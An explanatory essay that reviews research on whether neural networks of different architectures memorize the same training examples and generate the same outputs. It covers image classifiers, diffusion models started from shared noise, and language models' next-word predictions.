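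To test this, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of images in CIFAR-100 where a memorized training image made the network much more likely to classify a particular test image correctly. They found 1,015 pairs involving 888 test images, 774 of which depended on a single training image. When they removed the training images in these pairs, ResNet-50's accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the fall in its overall accuracy. Some of the pairs were near-duplicate photographs, which are common in CIFAR-100, but most were not.

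### What could make the sets differ

The argument above depends on both networks fitting their training data. A network that has too little capacity or stops training early may misclassify many unusual images even after training on them. If it gives a mislabeled dog its recorded label in 30% of runs that include the image and 1% of runs that don't, the score is only 0.29. The same image might score 0.95 with a larger network. The two networks would then differ mainly in how much they memorize, and could still rank the images in the same order.

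Training length has this effect in language models. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) applied the same with-and-without comparison to text. With more passes through a collection of news articles, scores rose consistently for about 59% of the examples and fell significantly for none.

Architectures with different inductive biases may also need to memorize different images. One network may have to memorize a rare image that another can classify using a general rule. *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks* (2022) reports average memorization, on its own measure, of 0.012 for a CNN trained on MNIST and 0.0013 for a fully connected network. But the test examples were chosen separately for each architecture, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much each would memorize the same images.

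### Extraction from language models

A language model doesn't predict a single label for each passage, so researchers usually test memorization by checking whether it can reproduce its training text. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) calls a passage k-extractable if the model, given the first k tokens (words or pieces of words), reproduces the next k tokens exactly.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models emit more memorized text when they are larger, when the passage occurs more often in the training data and when the prompt is longer. Each relationship is log-linear, so each doubling of model size, repetitions or prompt length adds roughly the same amount of memorized text. The pattern was more complicated across model families.

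Repetition and compressibility are properties of the data, so both should push any architecture toward memorizing the same passages. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) used web text with no duplicated sequences and found that the passages their models memorized were much more compressible than the rest. Lists and standard legal wording typically compress well.

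Extraction is a weaker test than Feldman and Zhang's because it doesn't include a comparison with models trained without the example. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* describes a model that exactly completed a list of medical abbreviations, although the sequence occurred only once in its training data. The lab calls this an illusion of memorization. A model that has learned what the abbreviations stand for could complete the list without having been trained on it. Two architectures may therefore reproduce the same passage because both have learned to predict it, rather than because both memorized it.

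### Agreement on how much

Most comparisons of language models report only how many passages each memorizes. An early example is *The Secret Sharer* (2018), which planted a secret sequence in a small collection of text and trained several architectures on it, each with about 620,000 parameters. All of them memorized the sequence, but the convolutional networks did so less strongly. They were also worse at predicting ordinary text, so they may just have learned less overall.

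In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) tested 20 models from six families on passages from each family's own training data. Larger models reproduced a larger share of the passages in every family, but the rates differed up to 100-fold between families. StarCoder, trained on computer code, reproduced nearly 10% of its sampled passages. Chen and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the training data, which seems plausible because code and other highly structured text made up a large share of what most models memorized. However, each family had different training data, so the study can't separate the effects of data and design.

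*Training Data Memorization & Performance for Large Language Model Architectures* (McGrath, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, comes closest to answering this question. It compares Mamba with the Pythia transformers, both trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection. Mamba reproduced more of its training text than Pythia at various model sizes and prompt lengths, even though transformers are better at copying text from a prompt. Mamba's outputs also made it easier to tell whether a passage had been in its training data.

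Mamba may have memorized more because it learned more from the same text. Earlier studies had found it better than similar transformers on standard language tests. But in McGrath's tests, Pythia did better on average at the larger sizes, while Mamba still memorized more, so general ability doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. The thesis has not been peer-reviewed, and its result needs replication.

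How a model generates text also affects how much memorized data can be extracted from it. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied models that start with masked text and fill in several tokens at a time, in any order. These models reproduced less memorized personal information than autoregressive language models. They also proved that filling in fewer tokens per step makes exact recall more likely, provided that additional correct context never makes the model's predictions worse. Some of the apparent difference in memorization may therefore come from the sampling procedure rather than from what the weights contain.

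The training objective can also affect how much a model memorizes, even when the architecture and data are fixed. Borkar and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on a million passages in two ways. With ordinary training, it memorized 0.17% of the passages. With distillation, which trains the model to match a larger model's probabilities, it memorized 0.07%.

### Agreement on which passages

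These rates don't measure whether different architectures memorize the same text. Suppose a transformer memorizes 10,000 of a million training passages and Mamba memorizes 20,000 of the same million. Mamba might have memorized all of the transformer's passages and 10,000 others, or the two might share only about 200, the number expected by chance.

Models within one family memorize largely the same examples. In experiments by Borkar and colleagues, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia memorized 96% of the passages that a 1-billion-parameter version did. The 12-billion-parameter version memorized about 80% of the passages that the 1.4-billion-parameter model did, but only 0.33% of all passages. A distilled model memorized 706 passages, fewer than the ordinary model, and both the ordinary model and the larger one had memorized 676 of them.

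Size still has some effect on the kind of text a model memorizes. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary prose made up 5.5% of the passages memorized by the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and 8.6% of those memorized by the largest one.

Borkar and colleagues trained Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 models on the same million passages with the same settings, and found that no two families memorized any of the same passages. The compressibility of passages was highly correlated between families (at least 0.95), but each family assigned low probability to the passages that the others had memorized. Borkar and colleagues conclude that each architecture's inductive biases determine which of the compressible passages it memorizes.

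An overlap of zero is hard to believe, though it would be strong evidence against Betker's claim if correct. The small OLMo-2 model memorized 0.40% of the passages and the small Qwen-3 model 0.86%. If the two had memorized passages independently, they would have shared about 34. For the models used as teachers in the distillation experiments, the rates were 8.90% and 3.45%, which would give about 3,070 shared passages. The real overlap should be even higher, since all the models are more likely to memorize compressible text.

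The cause may be how the study matched passages. Each family splits text into tokens differently, so the first 50 tokens of a document, and the next 50, cover different stretches of text for different families. Two models could have memorized the same sentence without the comparison counting it as shared. This is only a guess, and it doesn't obviously explain the low probabilities the models gave to one another's passages.

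Comparing the three families also doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. All three are transformers, and they had trained on different data before this experiment. A passage that resembles something in Qwen-3's earlier training data could be easier for Qwen-3 to memorize than for Pythia.

### An experiment that would settle it

No published study appears to compare which passages a transformer and a recurrent or state-space model memorize from the same corpus. Existing studies provide most of the design for such a comparison. *Hubble* (2025) trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether certain passages were inserted into the training text, but all of its models use the same transformer architecture.

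An experimenter could extend this to a transformer, Mamba and an older kind of recurrent network, all trained from scratch on the same tokens in the same order. The experimenter would insert each passage into the training data for a random half of the runs, with some passages appearing once and others four or 64 times. For each architecture, a passage's score would be the share of models trained with it that reproduce it, minus the share of models trained without it that do.

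The experimenter would then compare the scores between architectures and between separate groups of runs of one architecture. Both comparisons should use passages with the same number of repetitions and similar compressibility. Otherwise, any two architectures would seem to agree just because both memorize repetitive text. The models should also have the same test loss.

The main obstacle is the compute needed to train enough models. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, the ranking of examples began to stabilize only with about 192 models, and most of the experiments used 400. Training that many models for each of several architectures would be practical only if the models were small. A first step that needs less compute would be to give Mamba and Pythia the same passages from the Pile and count how many both reproduce. Pairs of Pythia models of similar size could give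 a rough baseline for the overlap within one architecture.

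## Do image generators with different architectures produce the same pictures?

Agreement between image generators would be stronger evidence for Betker's view than agreement between classifiers. Two classifiers choose from the same short list of labels, so they can easily give the same answer. An image generator sets thousands of pixel values, and two generators could both make convincing pictures without ever making the same one. Researchers can test for agreement directly with diffusion models by starting two of them from exactly the same noise.

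### How the noise and the network determine the picture

A program adds random noise to each training image, and the network, called a denoiser, learns to estimate the original from the noisy version. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and D(x, σ) the network's estimate for a noisy image x.

To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise at a high σ and lowers σ in steps. The simplest deterministic rule for moving from σ to a lower level σ′ is

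new x = D(x, σ) + (σ′/σ) · (x − D(x, σ))

Each step keeps the network's current estimate and shrinks the remainder in proportion to the noise. Nothing random happens after the start, so the starting noise and D determine the picture. Two networks that compute the same D will produce the same picture from the same noise, whatever their architectures. Some samplers add fresh noise at every step, and that noise must also be the same for both networks.

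### Twenty models and 10,000 starting points

*The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, first released in 2023) compared 20 combinations of model and sampler, all trained on CIFAR-10. Eighteen used a U-Net, the usual design for diffusion models, which shrinks an image to a coarse version and then builds it back up to full size. The other two used transformers, DiT and U-ViT. Some models learned from scratch and others by distillation from an earlier model, and they used different schedules for adding noise.

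The researchers gave every model the same 10,000 noise images and compared the resulting pictures in pairs. To measure similarity, they used a network designed to detect copied images, which converts each picture into a list of numbers. The similarity of two lists is at most 1. The reproducibility score is the share of pairs with a similarity above 0.6. This threshold is fairly strict, since pairs above 0.4 already look very much alike.

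Among seven models that represent the main types, including U-ViT, the least similar pair had a reproducibility score of 0.7. A simpler measure gave almost the same result. In the least similar pair by that measure, 68% of the pictures differed by an average of less than 15 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255. All 20 combinations had reproducibility scores above 0.6.

Chance can't explain scores this high. Zhang and colleagues also compared generated pictures with thousands of training images. When the training set was large, a generated picture generally had no match above 0.6, so two unrelated pictures would almost never match.

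Zhang and colleagues used one model to generate a new training set, then trained a second model of the same design on it. The two models had a score of 0.80, a rough baseline for models that share a design. The second model never trained on real photographs, so two models of this design trained on the same photographs might agree even more.

Architecture seems to have some effect, because models with similar architectures had higher scores. But so did models distilled from similar teachers. Most of the networks came from earlier projects with their own training procedures, so the comparison doesn't isolate architecture. Even with all these differences, most of the pictures were recognizably the same.

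This supports Betker's claim that convolutional and ViT diffusion models produce the same images, but several of the U-Nets are not purely convolutional. They follow a design called DDPM, which combines convolutions with attention layers, the part of a transformer that relates distant positions. This makes them more similar to transformers.

Models that generate a requested category also agree. Given the same noise and category, such as "plane", a U-Net and a transformer produced similar pictures. Zhang and colleagues also found agreement among five models trained on ImageNet, though they lowered the similarity threshold to 0.4 because ImageNet is more complex.

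### A training set of two points

With a small training set, there is a simple mathematical reason for the agreement. Suppose the training set contains only two images of one pixel each, with values −1 and +1. The program picks one at random and adds noise, and the denoiser sees the noisy value x. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the original was +1 are

P(+1 | x) / P(−1 | x) = exp(−(x − 1)²/2σ²) / exp(−(x + 1)²/2σ²) = exp(2x/σ²)

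Training rewards a low average squared error, and the guess with the lowest expected error is the average of the possible originals, weighted by their probabilities. Here that average is P(+1 | x) − P(−1 | x), which simplifies to

D(x, σ) = tanh(x/σ²)

For x = 0.5, the best guess is 0.12 when σ is 2, 0.46 when σ is 1 and 0.96 when σ is 0.5. When there is a lot of noise, the two images are almost equally likely to have produced x, so the best guess stays near 0, their average. When there is little noise, the best guess is nearly +1.

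Starting from x = 1.5 at σ = 2, the sampling rule gives:

| Noise level σ | Current value x | Best guess tanh(x/σ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | |

With small enough steps, every positive start leads to +1 and every negative start to −1. The sampler never produces anything else.

The same reasoning works for real images. The best estimate is a weighted average of all the training images y₁, y₂, …, with yᵢ weighted in proportion to exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖²/2σ²), so images closer to x count for more. This formula does not depend on the architecture. Zhang and colleagues found that networks trained on small subsets of CIFAR-10 produced nearly the same pictures as the formula, and that their training loss approached the lowest possible value. They call this the memorization regime.

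Betker's claim applies most directly to image generators. Given enough weights and training, any sufficiently flexible architecture should converge to the same optimal function, which depends only on the dataset. But a generator that reaches this optimum can only reproduce its training images. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, point out that any originality must come from a model's failure to reach it. If different architectures produce the same new pictures, they must therefore fall short of the optimum in similar ways.

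### From copies to new pictures

When Zhang and colleagues increased the size of the training set, agreement between models fell and then recovered. After the recovery, in what they call the generalization regime, the models produced matching pictures that were not in the training set. Most diffusion models in practical use are in this regime.

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, made the transition easier to see by training pairs of U-Nets on separate sets of face photographs, with no image in common. They started both networks in a pair from the same noise:

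- With 1 to 100 training images each, both networks produced near-copies of their own training images, so their pictures differed.
- With 1,000 images, a picture still resembled a training image but was distorted in places.
- With 100,000 images, the two networks produced nearly identical faces, which no longer resembled anything in either training set.

The low agreement between the regimes may arise because networks with limited capacity can memorize only part of their training set, and different networks memorize different parts. The training set size at which copying stops also depends on the network. A large network may still copy from a training set that is too big for a small one to memorize, so the same data would produce copies from one and new pictures from the other. Adding weights to the small network would make the two agree again, because both would then copy.

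The result with 100,000 images is more surprising than agreement between networks trained on the same data, because the two networks had no training images in common. Their agreement therefore cannot depend on particular photographs. If the dataset determines the pictures here, it does so through general patterns found in any large sample of similar faces.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models learn the true distribution that the training images came from. Agreement alone doesn't establish this, because two networks with the same bias could converge on the same wrong distribution. Kadkhodaie and colleagues treat agreement only as evidence that the learned function no longer depends on which images were in the training set, and they test separately whether the function is correct.

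The researchers ran the test on artificial images for which they knew what a good denoiser should do. On images with smooth regions separated by smooth contours, the networks were close to optimal. On another kind, the networks also kept some wavy patterns that the best denoiser would have removed. The same patterns are useful for photographs, so the networks seem to have a built-in bias toward them that the data did not fully override.

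#### How much the average and the correlations explain

Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trained a convolutional U-Net and a diffusion transformer (DiT) on two separate sets of 30,000 small face images. The models generated similar pictures from the same noise, regardless of architecture or training set. These pictures were more similar to one another than to the nearest training image.

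They then replaced the network with a formula that uses only the average training image and the correlations between pixels. For a single pixel whose training values have mean μ and standard deviation s, the formula turns a starting value x at noise level σ into

μ + (x − μ) · s/√(s² + σ²)

In the example with training values −1 and +1, μ is 0 and s is 1. Starting from 1.5 at σ = 2 then gives 1.5/√5 ≈ 0.67, which is not in the training data, whereas the exact denoiser would return +1. For whole images, the formula reshapes the noise so that neighboring pixels vary together as much as they do in the training images.

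The formula's pictures were nearly identical for the two training sets and resembled those of both networks. Wang and colleagues also split the images so that the two halves had different averages or different variation. Networks trained on these halves produced pictures that were much less alike.

The experiment with unequal halves is good evidence that the networks need similar basic statistics to agree, but it doesn't show that these statistics explain all of the agreement. Pictures closer to the formula's output were more consistent between training sets, but the correlation was only 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in consistency. The formula also can't explain why networks agree on details that depend on more than the average and the correlations between pairs of pixels.

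### Does the architecture or the data make denoisers local?

A trained denoiser estimates each pixel mainly from nearby pixels, especially once most of the noise is gone. This property, called locality, could explain why models don't just copy their training images. Researchers disagree about what causes locality.

Kamb and Ganguli start from the design of CNNs, in which each output pixel depends on a limited neighborhood and the same filters apply everywhere. They derive the best possible denoiser under these two constraints. It still takes a weighted average of training examples, but it compares small patches instead of whole images, and each pixel can draw on a different training image.

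Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. An unrestricted denoiser could only return one of these. If each pixel depends only on a 3 × 3 neighborhood, the sampler can instead produce any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel has the majority color of its neighborhood. There are a great many such patterns, and only the two solid ones were in the training set.

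Kamb and Ganguli compared the theory's pictures with those that trained ResNets and U-Nets without attention layers produced from the same noise. On four datasets, the median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The theory also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process, each pixel depends on a neighborhood less than about five pixels wide, so legs can form in distant parts of the picture regardless of how many there already are.

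Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that locality comes from the data instead. Nearby pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so they are the most useful for estimating a noisy pixel. To test this, they measured how much each input pixel affected the center pixel of the output. The pattern was almost identical in a U-Net, in DiT and in the best possible linear denoiser, where each output pixel is a weighted sum of the input pixels.

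Changing the data also changed the pattern. In networks trained on aligned portraits, the pixels that mattered formed the outline of a face rather than a compact patch. When the researchers added a W-shaped correlation to the training images, a "W" appeared in the trained network's pattern.

The evidence favors Lukoianov and colleagues' explanation of why trained denoisers are local. DiT can relate any part of an image to any other part but still becomes local, so convolution can't be necessary. Kamb and Ganguli's results support this explanation too. Their U-Net could use the entire image at every step, but it relied on small neighborhoods late in the process. They also set the patch sizes in their theory by measuring trained networks, so the close match between the theory's pictures and the networks' shows that locality explains the pictures but not that convolution causes locality.

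The data may not be the whole explanation. Lukoianov and colleagues show that the best linear denoiser is local, but the best unrestricted denoiser compares its input with whole training images and only copies them. The data therefore favor local solutions only if something keeps the network from reaching the unrestricted optimum, and the U-Net and DiT must share that limitation. This fits the suggestion in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the common architectures have similar inductive biases.

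The shared limitation may come from the training procedure rather than the architectures. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) describes the two as complementary, because the architecture determines which functions a network can represent and the optimizer selects one of them. But its experiments use only U-Nets, since controlled comparisons between architectures are difficult.

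### Where the architecture changes the picture

Architecture should matter most when it prevents a network from using information that would help it model the data. Kamb and Ganguli found an example in CelebA, a collection of aligned portraits in which eyes and mouths appear in roughly the same places. In their ResNet, each output pixel could depend on an area of at most 17 × 17 pixels in a 32 × 32 image. Near the center, this area doesn't reach the border, so the network has no information about a pixel's position. Their U-Net, which did not have this limit, produced more structured faces from the same noise.

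Adding weights to the ResNet would not help unless they also enlarged the area that can influence each pixel, which would change the architecture.

Smaller differences in architecture can also visibly change the pictures. CNNs usually surround an image with zeros, from which the network can detect where the border is. Kamb and Ganguli trained a ResNet on handwritten digits without these zeros, connecting each edge of the image to the opposite one instead. The resulting pictures looked more like textures and less like digits, although the training data were the same.

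Attention also makes a difference. On CIFAR-10, a theory based only on local patches matched U-Nets without attention with a median r² of 0.90, but matched a U-Net with attention at only 0.77. The network with attention often seemed to start from the same arrangement of patches and turn it into a recognizable object. The U-Nets probably differed in other ways too, since Kamb and Ganguli downloaded the one with attention already trained.

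Models that generate matching pictures from scratch may produce different ones on another task. Zhang and colleagues had their CIFAR-10 models fill in missing parts of images, a task called inpainting. U-Nets still agreed with U-Nets and transformers with transformers, but agreement between the two types was notably lower.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two possible reasons but tested neither. The first is that their inpainting method corrects the picture at every step to match the known pixels, and this correction depends on how D changes when its input changes slightly. Two functions can have almost the same values but very different slopes. For example, adding 0.01·sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10. The second is that the partly corrected pictures are unlike anything the networks received in training. This is plausible because image classifiers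 also tend to differ more on unfamiliar images.

Earlier training can also reduce agreement between models, at least when data are scarce. Zhang and colleagues compared a model trained from scratch on a small subset of CIFAR-10 with one that was first trained on CIFAR-100, after which only its attention layers were trained on the same subset. The two agreed less than models trained from scratch did, and the pretrained model copied less. With a large CIFAR-10 subset, the earlier training had little effect.

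### Why GANs and VAEs don't match

Two older kinds of generator also turn random noise into pictures. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress images into short codes and rebuild them, then generates new images from random codes.

Zhang and colleagues tested two GANs on CIFAR-10 and two VAEs on MNIST. Neither pair showed the reproducibility that diffusion models do. The researchers take this as a sign that GANs and VAEs fail to learn the underlying distribution.

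The low scores don't support that conclusion, because two generators can produce the same collection of pictures but match them to different noise. Suppose one generator outputs its random input z and another outputs −z. If z and −z are equally likely, both generators produce the same distribution, but their outputs for any given input are opposite. Wang and colleagues describe the general version of this problem. Rotating the random codes of a GAN or VAE doesn't change their distribution, so one training run can end with a rotated version of another run's code without making the pictures worse.

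Diffusion models are trained on images with noise added directly to them, so the training task determines the best estimate of the original for every noisy image at every noise level. These estimates determine which picture each starting noise leads to. The agreement between diffusion models therefore depends on their training objective as well as their data. A GAN trained on the same dataset may learn the same range of pictures, but its training doesn't determine which picture it produces from a given noise.

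### What "the same image" means without shared noise

Betker also claimed that autoregressive models produce the same images as diffusion models. Zhang and colleagues did not test autoregressive models, and there seems to be no direct evidence for the claim. A low reproducibility score between the two kinds of model would be uninformative, as it is for GANs, because they don't start from the same noise.

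An experimenter could instead compare whole collections, generating 50,000 pictures with each model and training a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier did no better than chance on new pictures, it would have found no difference between the collections. This is a demanding test, since a classifier may detect traces of the generator that people can't see. As a baseline, the experimenter would also need to know how well a classifier could separate pictures from two diffusion models with different seeds.

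A comparison using text prompts would be closer to what Betker probably saw. Each model would generate many pictures from the same prompt, and the experimenter would check whether pictures from different models differed more than pictures from the same model. If both models usually produced a golden retriever on a lawn for "a dog in a park", they would share a tendency that the prompt did not require. To attribute that tendency to the dataset, the experimenter would have to train both models on the same images and captions.

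Researchers could also compare the models on pictures that neither had generated. An autoregressive model assigns a probability to any image, and a comparable value can be calculated for a diffusion model. If the same held-out photographs scored high under both models and the same ones scored low, the models would have learned similar distributions, even if they never generated the same picture.

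## Do language models with different architectures predict the same words?

Language models allow a more direct comparison than image generators do. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can give two models the same unfinished sentence and compare their predictions. They usually compare the logarithm of the probability that each model gave to the word that actually came next. This log-probability is close to 0 if the model gave the word a high probability and strongly negative if it gave the word a very low one.

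### Three architectures trained on the same text

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained three small language models from scratch: a transformer with the Pythia design (160 million parameters), Mamba (130 million), and RWKV (169 million), a recurrent network that can process a whole sequence in parallel during training.

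The researchers trained all three architectures on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, for 4,000 steps. Each step used 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so each run used about 2.1 billion tokens. They trained each architecture with the same six seeds. For a given seed, all three received the same sequences at the same steps.

This design isolates the effect of architecture much better than comparing released models would, because the models here were trained on the same data in the same order and split text into tokens the same way. Released models with different architectures usually differ in their training data and tokenization, so they may not even be predicting the same units. The order of the data can also matter, as it did for Mutlu's digit classifiers.

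The models still differ in more than architecture. RWKV has 30% more parameters than Mamba, and the study took settings such as the step size from each architecture's original recipe where possible. It therefore compares each architecture together with its usual settings.

Michaelov and colleagues tested the models on about 78,000 words, each at the end of a different sentence fragment that did not occur in the training data. From training step 80 on, the log-probabilities that any two models assigned to these words at the same step had a correlation of at least 0.93, whether the models differed in seed or architecture. By step 80, the models had processed about 42 million tokens, or 2% of their training text.

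The 0.93 figure is a lower limit for both kinds of pair, so it doesn't show whether changing the architecture reduces agreement more than changing the seed does. Two transformers with different seeds also received the text in different orders, while a transformer and a Mamba model with the same seed received it in the same order.

### From single words to longer phrases

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. In "the cat sat on the mat", the 1-gram probability of "mat" is its frequency, the share of all words in the training text that are "mat". Its 2-gram probability is the share of times "the" is followed by "mat", and its 5-gram probability is the share of times "cat sat on the" is followed by "mat". If "cat sat on the" occurs 200 times and "mat" follows it 50 times, the 5-gram probability is 0.25. When a sequence never occurred in the text, Michaelov and colleagues used the next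 shorter one and multiplied its probability by 0.4.

They compared these probabilities with the models' predictions at many points in training. They also measured how similar each word was in meaning to the words before it. Besides their own models, they tested GPT-2 models and Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. All of them went through the same phases:

- The predictions first came to match word frequencies. A model in this phase gives common words such as "the" a high probability almost everywhere.
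- The influence of frequency then declined, and the predictions matched two-word sequences best, then three-word sequences, and so on up to five words.
- Finally, these influences leveled off.

The timing varied between models, and the larger ones moved further away from simple word frequencies.

Early in training, when the influence of frequency peaked, a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity to the context together explained 86% to 98% of the variance in log-probabilities, depending on the model. This was the best fit, and it then fell sharply. It never fell below 50%, even in the largest models, but the trained models' predictions clearly depended on more than these three things.

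The phases were also much the same for models trained on OpenWebText and on the Pile. The three predictors fit a model's behavior almost as well when the n-gram counts came from the other corpus. The results support Betker's view that architecture matters little, but not his view that the particular dataset matters a lot. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be the decisive factor. However, both corpora are mostly English text, so a more unusual dataset might have produced different phases.

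### How much agreement is a correlation of 0.93?

The square of 0.93 is about 0.865, so one model's log-probabilities account for 86.5% of the variance in the other's and leave 13.5% unexplained. That can still allow large differences on individual words. Suppose the log-probabilities of both models have a standard deviation of 3 across the test words, in natural-logarithm units. The difference between the models then has a standard deviation of

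3 × √(2 × (1 − 0.93)) ≈ 1.12

A difference of 1.12 means that one model gives the word about three times the probability that the other does.

Much of the correlation may also come from word frequency. Any model that has learned some English gives common words higher probabilities than rare ones, much as any classifier does better on easy images than on hard ones. Let R² be the share of each model's variance that the simple predictors explain, and ρ the correlation between the parts they don't explain. If both models weight the predictors in the same way, the correlation between their log-probabilities is

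r = R² + (1 − R²) · ρ

For r = 0.93, this gives:

| Variance explained by simple predictors (R²) | Correlation between the remaining parts (ρ) |
|---|---|
| 93% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.65 |
| 60% | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.86 |

Early in training, frequency, 5-grams and similarity to the context explain nearly all of the models' predictions, so two models could reach a correlation of 0.93 without agreeing on anything else. Later, these simple predictors explain less, so the same correlation implies considerable agreement on something else. If the models weight the predictors differently, the parts of their predictions left unexplained must agree even more closely.

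Michaelov and colleagues don't report the correlation that remains after accounting for the simple predictors. They have released their models and code, so it should be easy to calculate. It would show more about architecture than the overall correlation does, especially if compared with the correlation between two seeds of the same architecture.

Correlation can also miss differences in confidence. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates this with two models that use only word frequencies, whose log-probabilities correlate almost perfectly even though one model is more confident than the other. For example, one model might give three words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the other 78%, 20% and 2%. Both rank the words in the same order, but they would produce noticeably different text.

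The paper therefore uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two models p and q is

KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) · log(p(x) / q(x))

where the sum runs over all possible next words x. It is 0 only if both models assign exactly the same probabilities. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) gives a convenient way to estimate it for whole texts. One calculates the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for each text, and the variance of this difference is about twice the KL divergence. The approximation assumes that both models are close to the true distribution of the texts.

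A KL divergence between two architectures also needs a baseline, and a single pair of seeds may be a poor one. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared nine 410-million-parameter Pythia models that differed only in their seeds. Two of the models were much further from the others than the rest were from one another, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. An experimenter whose baseline pair included one of them could conclude that architecture makes hardly any difference.

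### Larger models with longer training

Betker's claim is about models with enough weights and training time, and the three small models had little of either. The Pythia models, by comparison, were trained on about 300 billion tokens. Architectures may agree early because they all first learn which words are common, and may differ later when they have to learn harder patterns. Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge that other models might develop differently.

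The closest large-scale comparison is between Olmo 3, a transformer, and Olmo Hybrid, both with about 7 billion parameters. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three quarters of the transformer's attention layers with Gated DeltaNet recurrent layers and trained the hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens. They kept most of the data and settings the same, but the second stage of training used a slightly different data mixture and twice the batch size, so small differences between the models may not be due to architecture.

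Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, gave a transformer and a hybrid model the same passages of prose, code and markup and compared the probabilities they assigned to each token. The average differences were small. In prose, the hybrid gave the correct token a probability about 3.9% higher for content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 2.4% higher for function words, such as "of" and "the". An increase of 3.9% would raise a probability of 20% to about 20.8%.

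The ordering of content and function words held after Li and Merrill controlled for frequency, difficulty and several other token properties. They suggest that predicting content words depends more on tracking what a text has described so far, which recurrent layers may help with. There are also more nouns than prepositions to choose from, so a better model has more room to improve its predictions of nouns.

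The hybrid's advantage almost disappeared when a token completed a long phrase that had already appeared in the passage. Both models contain attention layers, which can retrieve the earlier phrase.

These figures are averages, so the two models could still disagree on individual words. For example, if the hybrid gave half the words twice the transformer's probability and the rest half the transformer's probability, the average log difference would be zero.

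Li and Merrill also compared a transformer, a hybrid and a purely recurrent network, each with 1 billion parameters and trained on matched data with matched budgets. The transformer and the recurrent network had about the same average loss, especially late in training, but the recurrent network was better at predicting content words that did not continue a repeated phrase. On tokens that completed a repeated sequence of five tokens, its loss was consistently 0.10 to 0.20 higher than that of the models with attention. Those models therefore gave the correct token a probability about 11% to 22% higher.

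This is the clearest evidence here that models with equal average loss can make different predictions, though the differences are modest. It also suggests that architecture affects more than efficiency, which Betker later came to see as its main effect. Olmo Hybrid was more efficient in one respect, needing 49% fewer training tokens than Olmo 3 to reach the same accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. But if architecture affected only efficiency, two models with the same average loss should also have about the same loss on each kind of token.

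### The order in which models learn grammar

Average loss is a poor measure of which rules of language a model has learned. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues, 2021) studies these rules with BLiMP, a set of 67 grammar tests with 1,000 sentence pairs each. Each pair has two nearly identical sentences, one acceptable ("The groups buy") and one not ("The groups dislike"). A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

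Choshen and colleagues recorded each model's accuracy on all 67 tests throughout training and correlated these accuracies between models. They trained two transformers of different sizes, both based on GPT-2. At points where the two predicted text equally well, the correlation was above 0.9. The models also tended to be right and wrong on the same pairs of sentences (κ = 0.83).

These two figures come from comparing different sizes of one architecture, so they are weak evidence about different architectures. Choshen and colleagues compared their small transformers with finished models from other projects and found correlations between 0.6 and 0.8. Their transformers were more similar to an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, than to a much larger GPT-2.

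The main reason for this was probably the difference in ability, since models were generally most alike when their average accuracy was the same. The training data also differed. The LSTM had learned from Wikipedia, as the small transformers mostly had, while GPT-2 had learned from web pages. But when Choshen and colleagues retrained a small transformer on web pages, the large GPT-2 was still the least similar model, so the data was not the main reason.

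Changing the dataset reduced the correlation between small transformers more than changing the seed did, but this effect shrank as training continued. We would expect it to grow if the dataset alone determined which rules a model learns. However, all the datasets were in English, and models trained on any large collection of English text have to learn mostly the same grammar.

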